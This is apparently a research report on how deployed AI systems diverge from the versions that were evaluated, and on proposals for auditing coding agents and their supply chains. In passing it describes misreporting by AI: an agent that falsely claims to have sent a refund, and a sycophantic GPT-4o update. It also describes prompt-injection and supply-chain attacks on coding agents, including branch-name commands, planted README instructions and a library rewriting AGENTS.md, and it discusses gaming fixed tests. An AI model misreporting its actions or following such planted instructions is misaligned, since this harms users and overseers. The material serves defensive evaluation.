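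One probe examined safety redirection, in which a system steers the user towards something safer instead of refusing or fulfilling the request. For example, someone who asks about dangerous doses of a drug might get a helpline number. A test that only counts refusals would miss this protection. But the probe can't show whether the redirection comes from the model's training, its system prompt or a separate filter, and therefore whether the same model would respond that way in another product.

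Redirection also makes grading harder. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) graded responses using a language model with 12 differently worded sets of instructions. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the instructions. Two evaluators could therefore report very different results for an unchanged system.

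Another probe found that DeepSeek V3's behaviour varied between endpoints, the addresses to which programs send their requests. Several companies can offer endpoints for the same open-weight model. The probe can't establish whether the cause was a different version of the weights, an added system prompt, a filter or something else in the hosting software.

A test of another model suggests how large such gaps can be. In *the name is not the model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher describes sending the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in June 2026, both through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many model providers. The system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible. Eleven other models graded the responses. By their median verdict, 57% of the responses through OpenRouter were harmful, compared with 12% through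 Google.

Almost all of the gap came from less extreme requests, such as those about fraud and hacking. Both routes refused most requests about weapons capable of mass harm, so an evaluator who tested only catastrophic risks would have found little difference. The experiment involved one model name and one router, so it shows that a large gap can occur but not how common such gaps are. It also can't show that the two routes used different weights.

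The language probe tested a single deployment, and its behaviour depended on the language of the request. A model with fixed weights can also behave differently in different languages, as Kimi K2 Thinking did in CAISI's censorship test, so this result isn't evidence that anyone changed the system after testing it. But a safety score from English requests may not apply to people who use the service in another language.

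The last probe repeated queries over 30 days with deterministic settings, which are meant to make a system give the same answer every time. The behaviour still varied. A developer might have changed the weights or a filter, but servers can also compute slightly different results from one request to the next. Thirty days is too short to estimate how often a service changes over a year.

Other measurements have found large changes over time. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested whether agents would carry out particular tool calls when their memory contained conflicting instructions. Between the first and second halves of the tests, the rate at which GPT-4o-mini made those calls rose from 27.4% to 81.0%, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 38.9% to 4.5%, even though the endpoint names stayed the same. A developer who tested GPT-4o-mini in the first half would have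 badly underestimated the risk in the second.

### How a served system can change

Routing can change a product's behaviour without any change to its models. The card for OpenAI's GPT-5, the 2025 product with a router, reported separate results for models called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Suppose that one model gives a harmful answer to 1% of risky requests and another to 4%, and that the router sends a share *w* of these requests to the safer model. If both models receive similar requests, the product's rate is

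*w* × 1% + (1 − *w*) × 4%.

With *w* at 80%, the rate is 1.6%. If the company adjusts the router to save money and *w* falls to 50%, the rate rises to 2.5%, although neither model's scores in the card would change. These percentages are invented, but an outsider would have trouble working out the real ones. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine developers' APIs disclosed how a request had been routed. OpenAI's API did offer a dated version, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI did not state in the card which dated version had produced the results.

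System prompts and filters can also differ between companies that offer the same model. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. A customer who moves from Azure to OpenAI's API may therefore lose a protection without changing models.

A filter can also fail when the model beneath it changes. Some filters read embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text internally. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) shifted these embeddings by an angle of about one degree. The filter's score on ROC-AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. It assigned high confidence to 72% of its mistakes, so an operator watching its confidence might not notice the failure. These shifts were artificial, and a real update could do more or less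 damage, but a developer that changes the model should test its old filters again.

Hosting companies often compress a model's weights by storing each number less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run but can affect its answers. Together AI says it serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4. Groq, another host, does not say what precision it uses for the same model.

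The hosting software also matters, especially for agents. It limits the length of responses and includes a parser, which turns the model's text into tool calls. If the parser fails to recognise a harmful tool call, the action never runs, and a safety test that checks only the outcome may count the model as harmless. *IBIB* (2026) argues that benchmarks which don't check the hosting route can't distinguish a model's failure from a limit imposed by the route, but it found no documented case of a published benchmark confusing the two.

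A silent update is a change that affects users' experience but that the provider hasn't disclosed and linked to a specific version and date. A provider can also announce an update but keep the old name, so a program that uses the name starts receiving answers from a new model. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" identifier pointed to ten documented releases over 19 months. The company published notes about them, but a safety result that gave only that name could have referred to any of the ten.

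Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) formalize this problem in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. Let *i* be a model's public name, *c* the circumstances of a request, such as its time and region, and *r*(*i*, *c*) the complete system that answers. A safety claim is "bound" over a set of circumstances *C* if *r*(*i*, *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. If it isn't, the claim may be true of the system the testers examined, but a later user can't tell whether it applies to the one they are using.

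They then checked OpenAI's system fingerprint, a code that the API returns with its answers to indicate the configuration behind them. Across 69,600 readings for six model names over two months, none of the names, including the dated versions, had a fingerprint stable enough to meet their definition. Maintenance that has no noticeable effect on the answers can change a fingerprint, so the code is a poor way to identify a tested system, and its instability doesn't show that the system became more dangerous.

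An assistant with memory saves notes about a user and adds them to later prompts, so its input differs from what it received in testing even if its weights are the same. A note such as "this user is a security researcher" might make it more willing to help with an attack. To cover this, evaluators would need to test the model with realistic memories, including false ones that an attacker had planted.

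Learning during use would change the model itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Under the usual approach, the developer trains CodeBot, freezes its weights, evaluates it and releases it, and people use the frozen version for months. If CodeBot kept learning from its work, there would be no final version to evaluate. Even a perfect chain of custody at release would then show only that the system started out as the one evaluated.

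### Comparing a served model with a reference copy

Statistical tests can sometimes detect that a served model differs from the one that testers evaluated, but they require a reference copy whose identity is certain. For an open-weight model, a tester can download the weights, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, and run them privately. Outsiders have no such copy of a closed model, so they usually compare its current answers with ones they saved earlier.

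The tester begins with the null hypothesis, which is the assumption that there is no difference. In this case, it states that both systems give each possible answer *y* to a prompt *x* with the same probability:

*P*_served(*y* | *x*) = *P*_reference(*y* | *x*).

The tester sends the same prompts to both systems and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. If that probability is below a chosen limit, usually 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

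A model's responses to the same request normally vary somewhat, even when nobody has changed the system. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. For 32% of the prompts, whether the model refused, partly complied or complied changed at least once. A single request that a model refused last week and answers today is therefore very weak evidence of an update.

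Suppose that a tester sends 100 harmful requests to each system. The reference copy gives 10 harmful answers and the served system gives 18. The combined rate is 14%, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.14 × 0.86 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 4.9 percentage points.

The observed 8-point difference is about 1.6 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time, so the tester can't reject the null hypothesis. With 400 requests to each system and the same rates, the standard error halves to about 2.5 points, and chance would produce a gap that large only about 0.1% of the time.

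A tester can also work out the sample size in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the 5% level, the number of requests to each system is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 18% takes about 290 requests to each system, while distinguishing 10% from 12% takes about 3,800. Detecting a gap as wide as the one between the two Gemini routes would take only about 15. Detecting small changes in safety therefore takes a lot of work, particularly if someone has to grade every answer.

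*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a cheaper method. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to each candidate token, which some APIs return as a log probability. The tester requests a single token many times, averages each candidate's log probability and checks whether the averages have changed since earlier tests. This can detect small changes in the model without anyone reading a full answer.

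Frequent testing produces false alarms. If a tester checks an unchanged service once a day for 30 days at the 5% significance level, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The tester should set a stricter level for each check or repeat any test that raises an alarm.

A real difference still doesn't show that the system has become less safe. The test checks for any difference in the answers, so it might detect a change in writing style, or a new filter that blocks more dangerous requests. Nor does a difference prove that the provider swapped the model. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a system prompt added by the provider can change the wording of answers enough to make a text-based test falsely indicate a substitution. To find out whether safety has changed, the tester has to compare harmful behaviour directly, using the same grading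 method for both systems.

Passing the test doesn't prove safety either. The model may behave as before on the tester's prompts but differently on others, and a provider that knows the prompts could preserve its answers to them. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest complementing such tests with cryptographic attestation, which would provide evidence from inside the provider's servers of what is running. It would have to cover the system prompts, filters and routing as well as the weights. Otherwise, it could correctly certify the model even though another component had changed.

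### The case for changing a system after its evaluation

Developers have good reasons to keep changing their systems. Freezing a product after its evaluation would keep it identical to the version tested, but would also leave every fault that users and researchers found later unfixed. If OpenAI had needed to repeat its full evaluation before repairing ChatGPT agent, for instance, customers would have been exposed for longer.

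In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI attributed this to training that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and rolled the update back within four days. The episode shows that the ability to update a served model quickly can limit damage as well as cause it. Users saw the same model name throughout.

Abraham and Bucknall propose matching developers' obligations to the size of the change. A significant change in dangerous abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, while a smaller measured drift would require updated documentation. Developers would record changes to components such as filters or routers in a public log within a fixed time. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to object to the cost, the extra exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. The hard part would be choosing the thresholds, because developers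 could tune a system to stay within them on the standard tests while it changed in other ways.

Smaller checks can make frequent updates safer. In *SURE*, Han, Jung and Lee propose running the old and new versions on the same fixed set of prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. If an update fixes 30 failures among 1,000 prompts but introduces 10 new ones, the overall score improves by two percentage points, and only the paired comparison reveals the 10 prompts that the old version handled safely and the new one does not. Depending on the results, the method recommends releasing the update, blocking it or sending it for human review.

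OpenAI also tries to predict how a new model will behave in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes taking past conversations with identifying details removed, keeping the beginning of each and having the new model write the next response. Real conversations are less likely than invented ones to look like a test. But OpenAI acknowledges that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour just below that rate could still occur nearly 500 times a day on a service that handles 100 million messages a day.

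Developers have a stronger case for secrecy about filters. If a company published a filter's exact rules or the score at which it blocks a request, attackers could adjust their wording until the request passed. The chain-of-custody criterion doesn't require that much detail. From a version label, customers could learn that a filter had changed without learning how it works. Attackers would also learn when to retry old jailbreaks, but they can already find that out by sending them.

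## Proposals for testing installation and runtime behaviour

Even if customers could confirm that the model they were served was the one in the system card, they would still know little about the program on their laptop that calls it. Researchers, security companies and government bodies have proposed ways to test that program and how it reaches the user. Most of these proposals rest on the view that safety depends on the whole system and its surroundings, so testing the weights alone can't establish it.

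### The argument for testing systems

*AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, illustrates its argument with phishing emails. A phishing email is usually an ordinary message asking the reader to open a link before some deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model that writes the email never sees. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all, including ordinary marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

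Coding agents lack context in a similar way. A command to install the latest version of LiteLLM was safe on 23 March 2026 and dangerous for part of the next day. The command was the same on both days, so writing it more carefully would not have helped, and the package itself needed a separate check.

The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and it says its argument applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. It also accepts exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. It argues that testing models has some use but covers too little.

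Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives testers instructions based on the same view. A general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot built on it might invent a refund policy. An agent with access to payments might send the wrong refund or falsely claim to have sent one. To find such faults, testers should use the product as a customer would, with its real tools, filters and memory, but in an environment cut off from live systems. They should also record the agent's steps and compare them with what it reported.

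These tests have no universal pass mark, so the institute suggests two ways to judge the results. Testers can list failures that are unacceptable at any rate, or compare the product with its previous version, a similar product or a person doing the same job. Both methods suit coding agents well, but the guidance starts with an application that is already running and has no step for checking how it was installed.

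### What a model takes with it into each product

A good defence of model testing against this argument is that a model's capabilities go with it into every product. If a model can build a working attack on a web browser, its developer needs to know before anyone puts it into a thousand applications, and one set of tests serves them all. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call for wider audits but describe such models as shared components of many services. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to give early warning of what attackers could do with new models. To do that, testers need the best attacking tools they can build, whatever product the model ends up in.

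In the earlier notation, a product test measures *s(h)* for the one harness *h* that customers use, while a capability evaluation is meant to find *C*, the highest rate in any harness. A product can have a low *s(h)* while someone with different tools gets much closer to *C*, as Project Naptime did with GPT-4 Turbo.

This problem is more serious for open-weight models, because people can run downloaded weights without the developer's filters and monitoring. A test of Moonshot's own app would show very little about what someone could do with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the ability to monitor requests a possible safety advantage of closed models.

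The case for system tests is strongest for harm to a product's own users, who use the harness, filters and update mechanism that come with it. The case is much weaker for harm caused by attackers who can choose their own. A developer of a coding agent has to consider both groups, and doing one kind of test doesn't reduce the need for the other.

### Watching a package as it installs

VentureBeat's main technical proposal is to test how packages behave during installation. A tester installs a new package on an isolated machine and records which files it opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. VentureBeat points out that the test shows what a package does, which an attestation of where it was built does not. The test could have exposed the TanStack packages, which collected passwords despite having genuine attestations.

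VentureBeat proposes that companies that buy AI products do this testing. Registries and security firms could do it more efficiently, because one test would serve everybody who installs the package. The test machine must not hold real credentials, because an attacker could steal them, as happened when the security company's scanner ran Mythos 5's package.

Malware can also stay inactive until after a test ends. According to VentureBeat, one of the TanStack worm's files ran when a program loaded the package, which could be long after installation. The malware in Mistral's Python package also ran only when the package was loaded, and only on Linux, so a tester who installed it on a Mac and checked nothing else would have missed the malware. The library in NVIDIA's demonstration stayed inactive unless it detected that it was running in a Codex container.

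False alarms are another difficulty, because many harmless packages run scripts or download files during installation. Suppose, using made-up rates, that one new package version in 100,000 is malicious and the test wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Testers would have to look through about 1,000 false alarms for each real attack. They therefore need a list of each package's expected behaviour, which its developer is best placed to write.

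### A question for the vendor

VentureBeat also wants customers to ask each AI vendor whether it red-teams its release pipeline, which means paying people to attack the pipeline. The question covers how build machines are isolated, what publishing tokens can do, install hooks and the checks before publication. The vendor would have to give the date and scope of its last assessment, and VentureBeat would treat a missing date or scope document as a finding.

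This takes the customer almost no effort and could embarrass a vendor that has never done such work. But it shows only whether an assessment took place, not what the assessors found or whether anyone fixed the problems. OpenAI might have given a respectable answer in May 2026, because it was already strengthening its pipeline when the TanStack worm arrived. It would be more informative to ask how long the vendor took to notice an unauthorised release in its last drill.

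The question also covers only the direct supplier. Meta could have asked Mercor, but the trouble began two suppliers further back, with Trivy. VentureBeat suggests auditing the full dependency tree every quarter, which would reveal that Mercor relied on LiteLLM but would probably miss a malicious version that was available for less than three hours.

VentureBeat also advises projects to let only a particular branch and workflow publish packages, instead of approving a whole repository, as some do. This is sensible in general, but it would not have stopped the TanStack attack that prompted the advice, because the malicious code ran inside the real release workflow on the main branch, which the rule would have approved.

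### Checks in the harness and the operating system

Shan's recommendation to verify packages in the harness could work as follows:

1. The agent asks to install a package.
2. The harness finds the exact version and downloads its signature or attestation.
3. It compares the signer with the identity that the project has declared as its own.
4. It installs the package, refuses, or asks the user.

An evaluator can easily test how the harness handles package signatures by giving it packages with the right signature, the wrong signature and no signature, and recording what it does with each. The signature check follows fixed rules, so a few runs per case are enough, whereas a test of a model's judgement might need hundreds. The harness's developer could run the test before every release, and customers could repeat it.

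Deciding what counts as the right identity is the difficult part. In an earlier survey of 117 research projects, Shan found that citation metadata published in different places was inconsistent in 83.9% of the cases that could be cross-checked. This is only indirect evidence about signing keys, but it suggests that many projects would struggle to keep a list of trusted keys up to date. If a harness warned about every inconsistency, users would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The check would also still have accepted the TanStack packages.

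A harness also sees only part of what happens on the machine. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that a harness can inspect a command before running it, but has no control over the programs that the command then starts. If an agent runs a project's test script and the script installs a package, the harness may never see the package's name. NVIDIA's security testers therefore want the operating system to enforce the limits, because it can cover every program in the sandbox however it started. They consider three limits mandatory:

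- no network connections except to approved places
- no writing to files outside the project's folder
- no changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are, even if the user approves

An evaluator can turn each of these limits into a test by writing a script that tries to break it, having the agent run the script, and checking whether the operating system stops it. The third limit would have blocked the attack in which a library rewrote Codex's AGENTS.md file. NVIDIA prefers such limits to frequent requests for approval, because people who see many requests start to approve them without reading them.

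These limits can't protect the code in the project's folder, since the agent has to be able to change it. An agent that follows instructions planted in a README could still write a security flaw into the product without breaking any of the limits. Finding out whether an agent would do this requires testing the model and the harness together.

### A system card that lists components and fixes

In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software, propose extending the system card. Their Hazard-Aware System Card would describe how the system's parts fit together, which model versions it uses, what hazards testers found and which guardrails deal with them. It would also list the flaws fixed in each version. Ordinary security flaws already have public identifiers, called CVE numbers, and the proposal adds similar ones for safety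 hazards, such as ASH-2025-0023.

The worked example is a health chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice when users frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The developer assigns the problem an identifier, strengthens a filter, changes the system prompt and publishes version 1.3 of the card. A hospital using the chatbot could then see what went wrong, which parts changed and whether it had the repaired version, information that current system cards rarely provide.

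The build pipeline would keep the card current by generating most of it automatically, in a form that other programs can read. A customer's software could then block an update if the card had no security contact, or if it listed a hazard but not whether anyone had dealt with it. The paper addresses likely objections about cost, trade secrets and help for attackers. It argues that automation reduces the work, and that a company can publish the design and the general hazards while keeping exact jailbreaks and filter thresholds private.

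The proposal lets a card omit the agent's architecture, the hosting platform and the open-source components, and says the card should mention only flaws in the components it lists. A vendor could therefore leave out a library and every security fix to it. This information is most important for coding agents, so their cards should be required to include it.

The card also records a release without testing it. If an attacker controls the pipeline that generates the card, it could describe the intended release accurately and carry a valid signature even though the package contains something else. An independent party would have to compare the card with the package.

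### Faults that pass between components

Neumann and Singh call a failure a cascade if it appears only when several working components interact. They imagine an employee telling a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another classifies the combined text as a mental-health crisis, and a third passes a crisis plan to the model, which writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee ends up with a formal report on file, though they may only have had a bad afternoon.

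Testing the model would reveal no fault, because it responded sensibly to its input, while testing the finished chatbot might reveal the unnecessary report but not which component caused it. Neumann and Singh therefore want auditors to follow information through the system and record how each part changes it. The attack on ChatGPT agent in 2025 supports their case, since CAISI's testers had to combine two software flaws with a hijack of the model before the danger became clear.

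Such an audit needs access to components that different companies control, and usually no single company can see them all. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A system with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and, if each component can be on or off, 2ⁿ configurations. Ten components make 45 pairs and 1,024 configurations, before counting different versions of each. Auditors would have to choose the combinations that seem most dangerous and could easily miss one that causes harm.

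Neumann and Singh offer research directions rather than a finished method, and they focus mostly on prompts, filters and data in a running service. Their approach could also cover the path from Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor, but the auditor would have to follow credentials and packages as well as messages.

### NIST's work on agent standards

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, led by CAISI. The initiative covers the security and identity of agents and their ability to work with other systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that NIST plans to support industry standards, open-source protocols and research. CAISI asked the public for ideas about threats, safeguards and ways to assess them.

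Work on identity has produced the most detailed guidance so far. In *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, Booth (2026) and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and the system should log its actions in a record the agent can't alter.

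NIST has not turned these principles into a test, but an evaluator could. For example, they might give an agent a credential that works for one code repository for one hour, then check whether it also works on another repository or after the hour is up. They could also tell the agent to delete its own log entries. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology can't yet satisfy all ten principles, so many products would probably fail at first. NIST plans demonstrations and a practical guide.

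Even a product that passed these tests would have weaknesses. An install hook may run with the permissions of the developer's account, so the log could record a theft as the developer's action rather than the agent's or the package's. Short-lived credentials give a thief less time, but the TanStack malware needed only minutes.

NIST is also revising its advice on incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to issue guidance on agents and the AI supply chain, and may update its guide to managing logs. The plans came out of a workshop with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, the workshop report stresses the need for detailed records of models, agents, infrastructure and outside dependencies. An AI system may behave differently when investigators recreate an incident,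 so the original records may be the only good evidence.

### A record of every evaluation

Evaluators need such records of their own work too. During 2026, several developers and evaluators discovered that test environments they had thought were isolated were not. A commentary in SC Media responds by proposing that every evaluation leave a "receipt", which would record:

- the version of the harness or test environment
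- the network access that the run had
- the targets that the model had permission to attack
- the model and the safeguards that were switched on
- whether other customers shared the environment
- the date, and where to find the stored evidence

If the evaluator later discovered a fault in one version of its environment, it could look up every run that had used that version. The commentary calls for contracts that would require the evaluator to notify a customer of a serious fault in any environment the customer's tests had used, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. The contracts would also let the customer ask which of its past runs were affected.

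The harness should fill in the receipt's entry for network access by trying to reach an outside address at the start of each run and recording the result. If it only copies the intended setting, the receipt will list "no internet access" even when a misconfigured environment is online. The check takes seconds, and the harness can stop the run if the connection works.

Storing full transcripts of long agent runs is expensive, and stored logs aren't always useful. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) describes the US cybersecurity agency's warning that logs may not help investigators if their timestamps are unreliable or if someone has reduced them to summaries. The usual US federal standard is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Customers may use a model for longer than that, so evaluators should keep the short receipts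 for as long as anyone relies on the result, even if they move the transcripts to cheaper storage or delete them.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) also advises organisations to collect, retain and analyse evidence when an agent acts outside its limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, this includes preserving the model's weights and the test environment as far as an investigation requires. The receipt is a useful addition because it exists before anyone suspects a problem.

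Public reporting falls far short of this standard. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Evaluators may keep the missing details privately, but customers can't use them to work out why two scores differ.

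A receipt can show which test took place, but not whether it was well designed. The contractual rights would help customers, but not outsiders whose systems an agent had attacked by mistake. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the government's guidance for leaving victims exposed. Receipts could at least help an evaluator work out whom to warn.

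### An illustration: testing a release in three stages

The following hypothetical evaluation combines several of these proposals, and its numbers are only examples. An auditor receives a new version of a coding agent and has to decide whether it is fit for release.

In stage one, the auditor compares the package with its source. The auditor builds the program from the source code on a clean machine, without using the developer's caches, and compares every file with the developer's package. The release passes if:

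- every file matches, apart from listed differences such as signatures
- the package contains only approved types of file
- the signature is valid and the release workflow finished successfully
- every dependency has a fixed version that is at least seven days old

The approved list is there because of the Claude Code leak. The rule that should have excluded the 59.8 MB source map was missing from the project's files, so an auditor building from the same files would probably have produced the same map, and the two packages would have matched.

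In stage two, the auditor installs the package on new virtual machines running Linux, macOS and Windows. Each contains decoy passwords, SSH keys and agent settings that don't work anywhere. The auditor logs every file, program and connection during installation, the first start, a day of waiting and one automatic update. The release passes if it:

- never opens a decoy
- writes only to the folders that the developer has listed
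- contacts only the exact addresses that the developer has listed
- leaves no unexpected program running

The addresses have to match exactly because the attackers who targeted LiteLLM sent stolen data to an address that looked like one of the project's. Malware could still pass that check by sending data through a permitted service such as GitHub, but it would have to open a decoy to find anything worth stealing.

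In stage three, the agent carries out fixed programming tasks in the real product, with its normal model, filters and permissions. Each project contains an attack, such as a shell command in a branch name, instructions in a README, a poisoned configuration file or a dependency with a lookalike name. A successful attack only creates a marker file, and the auditor scores the result from the machine's logs. The agent also does the same tasks without the attacks, because an agent that refused all work would otherwise get a perfect score. The release passes if:

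- no command hidden in a branch name ever runs
- no attack that depends on the model's judgement succeeds in 299 trials of each kind
- the agent completes at least as many of the clean tasks as the previous version did

The number 299 comes from the formula for the upper bound in Shan's audit, rearranged to give the number of trials needed to rule out a success rate of *p* with 95% confidence:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

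With *p* at 1%, this gives 299 trials. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, the auditor would need 2,995.

The table shows how the stages would have performed in the spring 2026 incidents, assuming the auditor tested the actual faulty product or package.

| Incident | Package against source | Instrumented installation | Hostile repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex branch name | No, the flaw was in the source | No | Yes, because one attack uses a branch name |
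| LiteLLM | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Code source map | Yes, through the list of file types | No | No |
| TanStack | Yes, because the auditor's cache was clean | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes for the Python package; the npm versions did nothing | No |

The table overstates how well the test would work, because its author already knew about the incidents. Before BeyondTrust's discovery, an auditor might well have used only prompt injections in stage three and not thought to try branch names.

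Who runs the stages, and when, also matters. In both the LiteLLM and TanStack attacks, the malicious packages reached the registry without going through the project's normal publishing step. If the developers had tested every release before publishing it, they would have tested the legitimate version and missed the malicious one. Only a registry or a customer could have caught these packages, by testing them after they appeared and before anyone used them. Testing Codex would not have protected the two OpenAI employees either, because protecting them required checking the packages coming onto their devices.

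### What it would cost

Shan's most expensive model cost about $1 per trial, so 299 trials of each of ten attacks would cost about $3,000, and ruling out a rate of 0.1% would cost about $30,000. Real programming tasks would cost more because they take longer than a single installation, and somebody would also have to build and maintain the hostile projects. A large AI company could easily afford this for a major release. But at $3,000 a day, testing daily releases would cost about $1.1 million a year, more than most open-source projects can afford.

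The first two stages are mostly automatic, so they could run on every release, though the day of waiting could continue after publication. The developer could run all of stage three when the model, the permissions or the sandbox changes, and a small sample of it at other times. An urgent security fix shouldn't have to wait for 2,990 trials, since users remain exposed in the meantime. It should still go through stage one, because otherwise an attacker could avoid the checks by labelling a malicious release as urgent.

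Access is a problem mainly for stage one, because outsiders can install a public package and watch it but can't rebuild a commercial agent without its source. A developer could let an auditor work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement and publish the result with the package's checksum, so that customers could confirm they had the same file. Singapore AISI already expects evaluators of some sensitive systems to work this way. The auditor should receive a copy of the source but never the publishing credentials, because every outsider with access to a pipeline gives attackers another way in, as a security scanner did for LiteLLM's attackers.

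Testing could also turn into a checklist exercise. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have not widely adopted forms that evaluators must fill in by hand, partly because the forms duplicate work. Their own system collects what it can from existing records and accepts incomplete entries. That works for describing evaluations, but a release test can't accept missing results, because a vendor could leave out any test it expected to fail.

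A fixed set of attacks would also lose its value as developers learned to pass it. They might block the branch names used in the test without repairing the code that runs them, and a model might learn to recognise the hostile projects. The auditor should keep some attacks secret, replace them regularly and add new ones after each real incident. Publishing the failures and their logs once the developer has fixed the flaws would let others judge whether a pass was deserved.

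## What audits and laws ask for beyond model tests

A release test examines one package, but some of the faults behind the spring 2026 incidents were in how companies worked. LiteLLM stored its publishing credentials where a scanner could read them, and OpenAI's new protections had not reached two employees' devices. Finding faults like these before an attacker does requires examining the company as well as its software. An auditor could do that, and a law could require it, but most rules written for frontier AI cover what a model might do.

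### An audit of the whole developer

The fullest proposal for such an examination comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want independent outsiders to use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI or certify products, so they could gain from more auditing. But the paper openly states that the cheaper audits would establish little.

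An audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The auditor would look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance, which includes who decides on a release and whether staff feel able to object.

The main reason for this breadth is what the paper calls an abstraction error, where someone takes a correct finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

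- The auditor examines the best-known product while a less protected internal version carries more of the risk.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or a system prompt after the audit.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous together, for example when an agent chains several tool calls.
- The public API is well defended, but the machines that store the weights are not.

The TanStack worm suggests a variation on the last of these, in which a company could protect both its API and its weights but still lose the certificates used to verify that the program on its customers' laptops is genuine.

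### How much an auditor could promise

Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its cost figures are the authors' rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between the documents and what staff do | $300,000 to $600,000 |
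| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Some model internals, sample logs, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in anything not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, systems and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception and compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and hardware tests | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

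An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's evaluations, confirm that the company had followed its release procedure, and use statistical signatures to check that the audited model was the one in use. That check would close part of the gap between evaluated and served systems, although customers would have to trust the auditor's result.

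Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. They regard METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first AAL-1 audits. For now, then, an audit would look more like today's external model tests than the company-wide examination they envision.

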